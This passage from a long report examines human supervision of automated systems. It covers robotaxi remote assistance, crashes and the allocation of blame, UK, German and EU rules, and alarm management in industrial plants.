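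A third crash followed in Houston. In its report on that crash, Tesla gave the driver type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)", which it had not done in any of its other reports on automated driving crashes.

The remote operators made these errors while driving the cars, not while giving advice. In the Austin cases, the person who could see the kerb or barricade directly had called in someone who saw it through cameras. A monitor with a stop control could in principle have prevented the collision, but only by realising in time that the remote operator was making a mistake. A car at 8 mph covers more than five metres in 1.5 seconds. Both crashes happened below Tesla's limit of 10 mph, so the limit reduced their severity but did not prevent them.

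### How a remote assistance request works

The details vary between companies, but a request usually goes through five steps.

1. The vehicle's software meets something it cannot interpret with confidence, such as an unusual road closure. It may stop, or keep driving while it waits.
2. It sends camera images and other sensor data, together with a question or a proposed plan. Zoox's vehicles also transmit sound.
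3. The company's system assigns the request to an assistant. Waymo matches each request to someone with certification for that type of task.
4. The assistant looks at the scene and answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The vehicle's software compares the answer with what its sensors now detect, then carries it out, delays it or rejects it.

According to Waymo's letter, its remote assistants do not watch vehicles between requests, so they have not seen what led up to a request. They cannot see past a parked lorry by moving their heads, and a camera may show a flashing light poorly. Motional's staff receive data from the exterior cameras and sensors but none from the cabin, so they could not tell from this data whether a passenger was unwell.

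The scene around an automated vehicle changes while it waits for a remote assistant's answer. Waymo reports a median one-way transmission delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, but the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" because the assistant has to look and decide. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second moves about one metre in 250 milliseconds and 25 metres in five seconds, so the assistant's thinking time makes the advice out of date far more than the transmission delay does. In remote driving, by contrast, the transmission delay makes every steering correction late. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says nobody has established a comparable figure for remote assistance.

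Assistants also have reasons to hurry. Motional measures how long they take to connect and to resolve a request. Waymo measures both handling time and correctness, and after a mistake it immediately withdraws the assistant's certification and requires retraining. An assistant who wants another ten seconds to study an unclear picture therefore has to weigh speed against care.

Waymo says its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests before a remote assistant replies, so most answers make no difference. But some answers can decide the outcome, and the assistant may not be able to tell which ones.

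### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

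In this case the automated vehicle acted correctly until the remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the assistant's mistake was not unusual. Some of them passed before the assistant replied, and seeing them may have made the wrong answer seem more plausible. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

All seven companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would not follow unsafe advice, but his office thinks this incident casts doubt on the claim. The claim is more believable for advice the vehicle can check itself. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the vehicle can detect the cyclist and wait, as a car does in a video Waymo has published. But when a vehicle requests help to determine whether a bus's signals are active, its own interpretation is uncertain, so it has little basis for rejecting the reply. In this incident,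 the assistant formally had authority only to advise, but its reply let the car proceed.

The senator's office also asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence, since about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local one. Lacking a US licence seems unlikely to explain this mistake, because the assistant was in Michigan.

### What the companies disclose

None of the seven companies would say how often its staff help its vehicles. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but these percentages don't show how many interactions there were. The other answers were uneven.

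| Company | Remote driving | One-way transmission delay | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | 12-hour day or night shifts |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | 7¾-hour shifts, with a 10-minute break every 75 minutes |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | Not disclosed |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed | About 7.5 hours of active work |
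| Waymo | No | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Typically 9-hour shifts |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | Not disclosed |

Waymo withheld its ratio of assistants to vehicles, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly one assistant for every 43 vehicles, or somewhat fewer vehicles per assistant if part of the fleet is parked. With more than 400,000 rides a week, each assistant on duty supports about 34 rides an hour.

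Waymo's most senior assistants deal with collisions, the police and towing as well as answering questions. After a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, an assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had braked by itself. Waymo does not intend remote assistance to prevent collisions, so its assistants are responsible for a narrower task than Uber's safety operator was.

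### When requests arrive together

A small team can support a large fleet if vehicles need help at different times. Suppose 300 vehicles each send one request an hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds to handle. The requests would then take 150 minutes of work an hour, so five assistants would be busy half the time.

If a power cut darkens the traffic lights and 100 of the vehicles ask for help within the same minute, the five assistants can answer only ten requests a minute. The last vehicle waits ten minutes and the average vehicle about five, even if no other requests come in. Answering twice as fast would halve the wait but leave only 15 seconds to examine each junction. To answer every request within a minute, the company would need about 50 assistants, nearly all of them idle on an ordinary day. Waiting vehicles also block others, which may then need help themselves. The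 assistants still have no authority to drive and, like the overloaded board operator, now also have too little time to deal with everything promptly.

During a power outage in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's remote assistants could not keep up with requests from its cars. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed responses added to congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Some robotaxis blocked others. A commentary published by Stanford CIS pointed out that when remote assistance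 handles each vehicle separately, it may be hard to decide which one to move first.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. With a larger fleet, they produced more requests than the staff could answer. As the blackout went on, Waymo had its cars pull over and returned them to depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. It then changed the software to give cars more information about regional power cuts, which reduces the number of requests.

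Published estimates of how many remote operators a fleet needs vary widely. Grabbe and colleagues describe a calculation by Goodall of the number needed to keep the chance that no operator is free below the chance that an ordinary driver is medically incapacitated. He used a Waymo figure of one takeover every 17,847 km and assumed that each took one to ten minutes. He concluded that fewer than 400 operators could replace 3.9 million Uber drivers. The companies Ottopia and Einride instead assume one operator for every ten vehicles.

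Judging by Waymo's current figures, the number of takeovers is a poor guide to remote assistants' workload. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, so at Goodall's rate the fleet would need help only about twice an hour, yet the company keeps around 70 assistants on duty. It may staff for peaks, and its assistants also handle small tasks such as checking whether a car is clean. Grabbe and colleagues stress that any estimate of peak load depends on whether faults occur independently, and they do not in bad weather or when several vehicles travel in a line. They conclude that nobody yet has a valid estimate of how many vehicles one person can reliably supervise.

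### Studies of remote operators and bus drivers

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* tested whether better displays help people monitor a vehicle remotely. Eighteen postgraduates and research staff at Cranfield University monitored a simulated car or drone as up to three other vehicles converged on it. They used four camera views, a vest that vibrated to show a hazard's direction, or both. After each trial, they reported the hazards and rated their awareness and workload.

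In the Cranfield experiment, participants had lower awareness and higher workload with the drone, which could also face hazards from above and below. They rated the drone scenes as more demanding and harder to understand, but did not report having less attention to give. The vest improved their overall awareness ratings compared with cameras alone, without increasing workload, even when the screens were off.

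The improvement is in people's ratings of their own awareness. An earlier comparison of two awareness measures, which the paper cites, found that such ratings reflect confidence more than accurate knowledge. The hazards also began after about ten seconds of uneventful travel, so the experiment provides little evidence about attention in the sixth hour of a shift. A real vest could warn only of hazards that the vehicle's sensors had detected.

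Grabbe and colleagues estimate that a remote operator choosing between alternative paths would make an error between 1% and 30% of the time. They took these figures from general work on human reliability because they had no suitable ones for remote operation. Even at 1%, a company whose operators made 10,000 such choices a day would have about 100 errors a day.

In *It's not just a matter of getting technology into buses*, Silva and Cunha (2026) held three discussions with ten bus drivers in a Portuguese city about what supervising automation would do to their jobs. The drivers had 21 years' experience on average. They described how working conditions had made their present job worse, and expected the effect of automated buses to depend on working conditions, occupational risks, schedules and urban planning as well as the technology. None had worked with an automated bus, because their company's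 trial was cancelled due to the pandemic, but they had seen a video of one on a route with clear markings and no illegally parked cars. Their views on supervision are therefore predictions, informed by their knowledge of the roads.

Silva and Cunha warn that companies may leave drivers to handle the ways a real city differs from the system's ideal design. Most European trials of automated buses have kept a driver who must be ready to resume control, so the driver would need to maintain their driving skills even though the bus usually drives itself.

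### Whether a vehicle that can stop needs a quick answer

The companies reply that their vehicles do not depend on a prompt human response. Interiano writes that Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Zoox says its assistants never have to respond in real time to avoid a collision. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own figure. It covers the whole system, so it does not measure what remote assistance contributed.

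A calculation by Grabbe and colleagues supports the design principle. They consider a vehicle that cannot run without a working operator. In their example, the vehicle fails every 20 minutes and needs 5 minutes of help each time, and the operator fails once an hour. The average time between failures of the two together is:

1 / (1/20 + 1/60 + 5/(20 × 60)) ≈ 14 minutes

A vehicle and its operator together are less dependable than the vehicle alone, because a failure of either can disrupt the other. An operator makes the service more reliable only if the vehicle can operate without one.

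The companies' argument holds when the vehicle can detect that it needs help, reach a safe place unaided, and wait there without endangering anyone. A robotaxi that needs advice about a blocked side street can wait at the kerb for five minutes with little disruption. The Tempe car failed the first condition because its software detected the danger too late for the car to stop. Senator Markey's office objects that a vehicle might also need advice to reach a safe place. Waymo has a tool for one such case. A specialist can use it to prompt a car stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road to move off the road at 2 mph, but Waymo has used the tool only in training.

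Waiting can also keep a car safe while harming other traffic, as in San Francisco, where a stopped car obstructed everyone behind it. And being able to wait protects a vehicle from a slow answer but not from a wrong one. In Austin, the Waymo car had stopped for the school bus and could have stayed there until the children were on board, but it moved because a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer.

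## Who is blamed and what the law requires

The safety operator in Tempe looked up at the road only about a second before the car hit Elaine Herzberg. Uber had removed the second operator and disabled the automatic emergency braking. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight of the testing. Prosecutors brought a criminal charge against the operator, but not against Uber or the state.

### The moral crumple zone

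A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly protect the reputation of an automated system by taking the blame when it fails.

Elish claims that people may attribute more responsibility to an operator than the operator's limited control justifies, and overlook designers, managers and regulators who may have had as much control or more. This can happen without anyone intending it. An operator who had full control and caused an accident through carelessness is not in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, however angry the public may be. She writes about perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not about theories of legal liability. But she expects these perceptions to influence the law through news coverage and official reports.

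One of her two main examples is Three Mile Island. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error. An Associated Press story mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often poorly designed. Even the presidential commission, which described systemic problems at the plant, wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

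Her other example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft and never recovered. French investigators also pointed to training and to the feedback the aircraft gave its crew, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus knew before the crash that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Elish thinks certification encourages blaming the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

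She also discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. In this case, the blame fell on the manufacturer rather than the technicians. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the company. Moral crumple zones are therefore more likely when an accident gets wide publicity immediately and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

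Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often it happens. The operators in both of her main examples made serious mistakes, and she does not measure how much blame was justified given their limited control. Official investigators do not always focus on the operator. After the refinery accidents at Toledo and Milford Haven, they aimed much of their criticism at missing safeguards, poor displays and other things the companies controlled.

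### The Tempe prosecution

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona, according to Fortune. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the criminal case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. Polk (2019), that county's attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, in a letter that did not explain why. She also doubted that the video of the collision showed events accurately, and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Clearing Uber removed the conflict, so the case returned to the first office.

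Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash had only been a matter of time. The authorities said she was streaming a television show, but her lawyers said she was reading work messages while the show played on another phone.

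The prosecutor described Vasquez's duty correctly but left out how Uber had made it harder to fulfil. The case only partly fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so Vasquez had more control than the people Elish describes, and some of the blame was fair. Uber's decisions made her inattention more likely and more dangerous, but the company only paid a settlement.

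A criminal court decides whether each accused person is guilty and does not divide the fault between them. A civil jury can.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

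In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the compensatory damages at about $129 million and Tesla's share at about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs argued that the car did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, had no camera to check that the driver was watching, and did not brake for hazards outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla had misled drivers about what Autopilot could do.

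In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator and steering with one hand, which overrode the car's assistance. He therefore had far more control than a driver who only watches. This makes the jury's decision to assign Tesla a third of the fault more striking, and it is also the best reason to think the decision was wrong.

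The verdict shows that the nearest human does not always take all the blame. But how much a manufacturer owes depends heavily on who gets hurt. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. With the same division of fault, Tesla could therefore owe $243 million if a bystander dies and nothing if the driver dies.

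Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. If the court upholds the verdict, they want it to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages Tesla owes, which would reduce them to about $128 million. The plaintiffs defended the verdict in September (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

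Tesla has settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits since the verdict, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. Settlements compensate victims, but they produce no public jury finding on how to divide the fault.

### Experiments on blame

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people take drivers' ability into account when blaming them. They gave each of 250 people one of five descriptions of a crash. In each, a partially automated car had driven well for a long time, then met an unfamiliar situation and told the driver to take over at once. The driver failed to do so and the car crashed. In one version the driver had been paying attention. In the other four the driver had been distracted for a short or long time, either by choice (such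 as looking for a podcast) or because their mind had wandered.

Participants recognised that distraction made the driver less able to respond. They rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower than an attentive driver's on a 100-point scale. But their ratings of the driver's ability had no detectable effect on how much they blamed the driver. In Beckers and colleagues' statistical model, the driver's responsibility was about 65 points higher than the vehicle's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's. Participants blamed a daydreaming driver about as much as one who had chosen to look at a screen.

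The result is less damning than it looks. The question covered legal, causal, moral and role responsibility together, so a high rating may mean only that taking over was the driver's job. People also reasonably blame drivers who choose to make themselves less able to act, for example by drinking. That would justify blaming the driver with the podcast, but it is a poor reason to blame the daydreamer equally. Each participant read only one description, so nobody compared a more able driver with a less able one.

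Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described crashes to participants in which a car driven by both a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. One was the main driver and the other was the backup. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, they blamed the human more than the machine.

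In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery found a similar pattern when a machine hands a decision to a person just before harm occurs. Participants assigned most of the fault to the person, even when that person probably could not have done better. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally between them. Participants assigned more fault to agents that seemed more capable of moral judgement. In a final study, explaining the problems with machine-to-human handovers to participants seemed to reduce the bias somewhat.

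Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no bias toward blaming either humans or machines. In three studies with 628 participants, they described harm involving a human and a machine in driving, medicine or military operations. Participants blamed whichever agent had violated a norm. In the third study, the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

These findings may be compatible. In Meier and colleagues' scenarios, the human and the machine acted independently, and neither supervised the other. A supervisor has the additional duty of catching the machine's errors. When the machine fails and the supervisor does not step in, both appear to have violated a norm, as in Awad and colleagues' cases with two errors. On this explanation, people can blame the supervisor unfairly without a general prejudice against humans, as long as they accept a norm, such as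 constant vigilance, that humans cannot reliably meet. This is an inference from separate experiments, and a direct test would have to vary the supervisor's duty and ability independently.

Even people with no duty to watch can receive some blame. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments in which 2,668 participants judged the occupants of vehicles that had injured a pedestrian. Participants held the owner of a driverless car and the passenger of a robotaxi more responsible than the passenger of an ordinary taxi. They expected the occupants of driverless cars to foresee what could happen if they used such a car, but did not think these occupants had more control.

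All these experiments used short descriptions of imaginary events. A jury hears days of evidence about a company's decisions, so it may well blame a manufacturer more than participants in an online study do.

Supervisors' own sense of responsibility depends on whether they have a choice. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. In each, they had up to seven seconds to choose how to respond. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI system could block some as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

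Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible for the crash than the others. They also made better decisions in the first nine situations, because the only action available was the right one. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference to either result. A company can therefore make a process safer by removing the supervisor's choices, but the supervisor then approves decisions without feeling responsible for them. The participants had little expertise and faced no real consequences. Feeling less responsible also doesn't make a supervisor less responsible, and a court could still hold one liable for taking the only action available.

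### British and German rules for drivers

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role called the "user-in-charge", the person who could drive an authorised self-driving car but is letting it drive itself. The user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives, for example if it speeds. The company behind the authorised system answers to the regulator for the car's driving. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

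The car may issue a "transition demand", the Act's term for a takeover request. The immunity continues for a set period after the demand and then ends, whether or not the person has taken control. The Act does not give the period in seconds, but it must be long enough for the person to prepare and take over. The car must also be able to deal safely with someone who fails to respond. So the duty to drive returns only when the person should be able to fulfil it, much as Flemisch and colleagues' rule requires. In 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027, so the courts have not yet decided how long the period must be.

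Germany has allowed Level 3 driving since 2017, when it amended its Road Traffic Act. The driver may turn away from the road but must remain alert enough to take back control "without undue delay". The driver must take over when the system requests it, and also when the driver notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. The second requirement is harder to reconcile with permission to look away, because a driver absorbed in a film might miss something that a court later considers obvious. German law still treats the person who switches on the system as the driver, whereas a British user-in-charge has a separate status.

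A further amendment in 2021 allowed vehicles with no driver in approved areas, overseen by a "technical supervisor". The supervisor does not have to watch each vehicle constantly. When a vehicle signals a problem, the supervisor must assess the manoeuvre it proposes and approve it if appropriate, and must switch off the automated driving if necessary. The vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself and must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people. The role resembles remote assistance, but it carries a legally defined duty and the authority to stop the vehicle. Germany's 2022 ordinance also required technical supervisors to have a technical qualification and manufacturer training.

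In both Britain and Germany, victims can receive compensation without proving that the supervisor was careless. In Britain, the insurer pays when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable without fault, and compulsory insurance covers the claim.

None of these protections covers Level 2 drivers, who are legally driving the whole time. The law now protects Level 3 drivers the most, but they are becoming rarer as the German manufacturers withdraw their Level 3 systems and extend their Level 2 ones.

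### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems, not on the individual overseer. Articles 14 and 26 apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

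Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. This nearly makes Flemisch and colleagues' rule law, because a company may not give someone the duty of oversight without the means to carry it out. But the two articles set no minimum time to respond and no maximum number of alarms or systems per person. An overloaded operator would have to argue that the words "effectively" and "support" cover these limits.

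The duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems listed by their use and in August 2027 for systems that are part of regulated products. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Many of the plants and vehicles discussed so far fall outside the two articles.

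| System | Whether Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| AI safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water | Yes, from December 2027 |
| AI safety component in managing road traffic | Yes, from December 2027 |
| AI safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that needs an outside safety assessment | Yes, from August 2028 |
| Other AI that advises operators in a refinery or chemical plant | Generally no, because these plants are not on the list of critical infrastructure |
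| Conventional alarm that compares a measurement with a fixed limit | No, because it is generally not AI under the Act |
| AI that drives a type-approved car | Not directly |

The EU must take the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes new type-approval rules for cars. It does not have to do the same for Article 26, which requires overseers to have competence, training and authority. A power station that uses AI as a safety component will therefore have to train its overseers, but a private driver who supervises a car has no equivalent right under the Act. Toledo's alarm system would probably not have counted as AI.

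### Whether liability makes supervisors more careful

One argument for holding supervisors liable is that it motivates them to take care. A driver who expects to pay for a crash, or a safety operator who could go to prison for one, has a reason to put the phone away and watch the road. If the law excused everyone whose attention had drifted, some people would try less hard to stay attentive. Another argument is that victims need someone to sue, and the supervisor is much easier to identify than an error in a company's software.

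Liability can make drivers try harder, but it cannot make them able to do what they can't do however hard they try. Suppose a driving feature misses 100 hazards, each of which will cause a crash unless the driver acts. Attentive drivers prevent 80 of the crashes and distracted drivers prevent 40. If every driver is distracted, 60 crashes happen. If liability made every driver attentive all the time, 20 would still happen, because those hazards appear too late for anyone to react. If people can stay attentive only half the time, however hard they try, 40 crashes happen, and doubling the penalty prevents none of them. Preventing any of those 40 would require a change to the car, the road or the driver's role.

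The threat of liability may also add little for people who are already in danger. The drivers in the fatal Tesla crashes at Williston and Mountain View were risking their own lives, and that did not keep them attentive. Liability might motivate a remote assistant more, since the assistant is in no physical danger, but it might also make the assistant slower to answer or more likely to refuse permission whenever there is any doubt.

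Liability is fairer, and more likely to change behaviour, when it applies to an earlier decision that the person was still able to make well than when it applies to a slow response in the last two seconds. A driver can decide not to switch on an automated feature when tired, and a safety operator can leave a phone in a bag. The same reasoning applies to companies. Uber decided how many people to put in each car months before the crash, with time to consider the consequences.

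The need to compensate victims is a weak reason to hold the supervisor liable. Few drivers or safety operators could pay damages as large as those in Benavides, and under British and German law, insurance can compensate victims without the supervisor being blamed. A company can usually pay more, and it can also change the system's design.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that large verdicts against manufacturers could make them abandon features that would save lives, since a car with no driver assistance would never have exposed Tesla to this claim. How serious this is depends on the feature. Withdrawing automatic emergency braking would be a real loss because good evidence supports it. The evidence that Level 2 systems prevent crashes is much weaker, so discouraging a poorly monitored one might lead to few additional deaths or even save lives.

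## Ways to match duty, authority and ability

Designers can make a role satisfy Flemisch and colleagues' ordering by raising the supervisor's ability, changing their authority or reducing their duty, depending on what is missing. A bigger penalty does not give the supervisor more time or clearer alarms.

### Raising ability in plants

The usual remedy for too many alarms is *alarm rationalisation*. Engineers and operators ask of each alarm what would happen if nobody responded, what the operator should do, and how long they have to do it. They delete alarms that call for no action and assign a priority to each of the rest. According to NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022), the most common way to set priorities is a grid that combines the severity of the consequences with the time available to respond.

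Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues report that after a commissioning phase of about 15 months at a Kuwaiti refinery, surges in one part of the plant reached more than 450 alarms an hour for each operator. That is more than 75 every ten minutes, over seven times the threshold for an alarm flood. If nobody removes needless alarms, operators may find their own way to get rid of them. exida's *Solvay plant Reduces Downtime and Improves Safety through Alarm Management* describes a chemical plant in Texas where old alarms often filled three or four pages of the alarm summary and staff left the alarm horn disabled.

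Companies that sell control systems report large reductions in alarms. Emerson claims that a Rompetrol refinery cut its alarms in normal operation from more than two million a month to fewer than 50,000, mainly by eliminating alarms that were a nuisance or required no action. Honeywell's *Shell achieves 90% reduction in operator alarm loading* describes a site in Argentina where each operator had been receiving 60 to 80 alarms an hour, so a 90% cut would leave six to eight. According to Honeywell, a team at Irving Oil reviewed more than 4,000 measurement points in seven weeks and reduced the number of configured alarms by 35%.

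These are suppliers' success stories, so they show what is possible, not what a typical plant achieves. Emerson says that the refinery's new rate, about 3.5 alarms per operator every ten minutes, is within recommended limits, but the long-run maximum manageable rate in ISA 18.2 is about two. In an independent University of Southern Queensland study of plant alarm data, Hills estimated a more modest potential reduction of 30% from targeted suppression. He also found that engineers had given alarms high priority five to six times as often as the standard recommends, so the label did little to help operators choose which alarm to handle first.

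A lower alarm count can also hide a worse alarm system. Suppose a tank's level rises by one percentage point a minute. An alarm at 80% gives the operator 20 minutes before the tank overflows. If engineers move the limit to 95%, the alarm will sound less often, but the operator will have only five minutes. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* criticises relying on alarm counts. Its case study of an alkylation process, which makes petrol components, instead compares the alarms before and after rationalisation by how informative they were and whether operators could act on them.

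Deleting needless alarms helps less in an upset than on an ordinary day, because in an upset one fault sets off many accurate alarms. *State-based alarming* reduces these by changing the alarm settings when equipment changes its operating state. If a pump has stopped, the software no longer raises an alarm for low flow downstream. *Flood suppression* temporarily hides a whole group of expected alarms. If a failed cooling pump sets off 20 alarms and the software hides 15 of them, an operator who needs a minute to assess each alarm spends five minutes instead of 20.

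The software can hide an alarm that has become important. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* warns that suppressed alarms must become active again when they are relevant. At Toledo, the gas treatment plant was out of service when operators sent naphtha into it. A rule that silenced alarms from idle equipment could have hidden any warning from the tower as it filled. Engineers would have to make such a rule check for flow into the equipment as well as its official status.

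A better overview can help operators who have too many screens and alarms. A display of inflow against outflow, which would have helped at Milford Haven, could also have shown the Toledo operators that naphtha was going to the gas plant about 370 barrels an hour faster than the closed drain could remove it. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) propose a single interface for electricity control rooms, where operators watch dozens of screens. It would list the tasks that need attention in order of priority and show only the information and recommendations relevant to each. They did not measure whether this works, and they warn that operators who rely on persuasive recommendations could gradually lose their knowledge of the grid.

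Simulator practice is the obvious remedy for lost skill. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study of remote ship monitoring in which experienced operators were better at holding back unnecessary interventions and at handling emergencies with several alarms at once. That comparison does not show how much of the difference training could produce. Bainbridge pointed out that simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, and concluded that training should teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

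Adding operators increases the time available to assess alarms, but not in proportion to their number. If 20 alarms arrive every ten minutes and each takes a minute to assess, two operators can just keep up. If both spend two of those ten minutes sharing what they have found, they can assess only 16 and fall behind. If they don't talk, each may see only half the evidence for a single fault. Toledo had an extra person at the board on the night of the fire, and two operators shared the alarm flood at Milford Haven.

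### Raising ability in cars

A car can check whether its driver is paying attention. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared seven Level 2 systems on sale around 2017. Most inferred attention from the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane, and only Cadillac's used a camera facing the driver. Tesla's had the most stages of warning. It displayed a message to hold the wheel, beeped after 15 seconds, began to slow the car after about 30, and turned on the hazard lights after 37. At 120 km/h, a car that did not slow down would travel more than a kilometre in 37 seconds.

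Cameras have since become common, but their effectiveness depends on the rule that interprets their images. Ford's rule warned drivers after five seconds of continuously looking away, so it never warned those who kept glancing up from a screen just before then. Under a rule that allowed no more than six seconds of looking away in any ten, a driver who looked up for only 0.2 seconds in every five would get a warning after 6.2 seconds. The NTSB recommended this kind of change.

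A stricter rule will also produce more warnings for drivers who are checking mirrors or looking for a side road, and some will learn to ignore the warnings or look for a way round them. Even a perfect camera measures only where the eyes are pointing, and a driver can look straight at a stationary car while assuming that the automation will brake for it.

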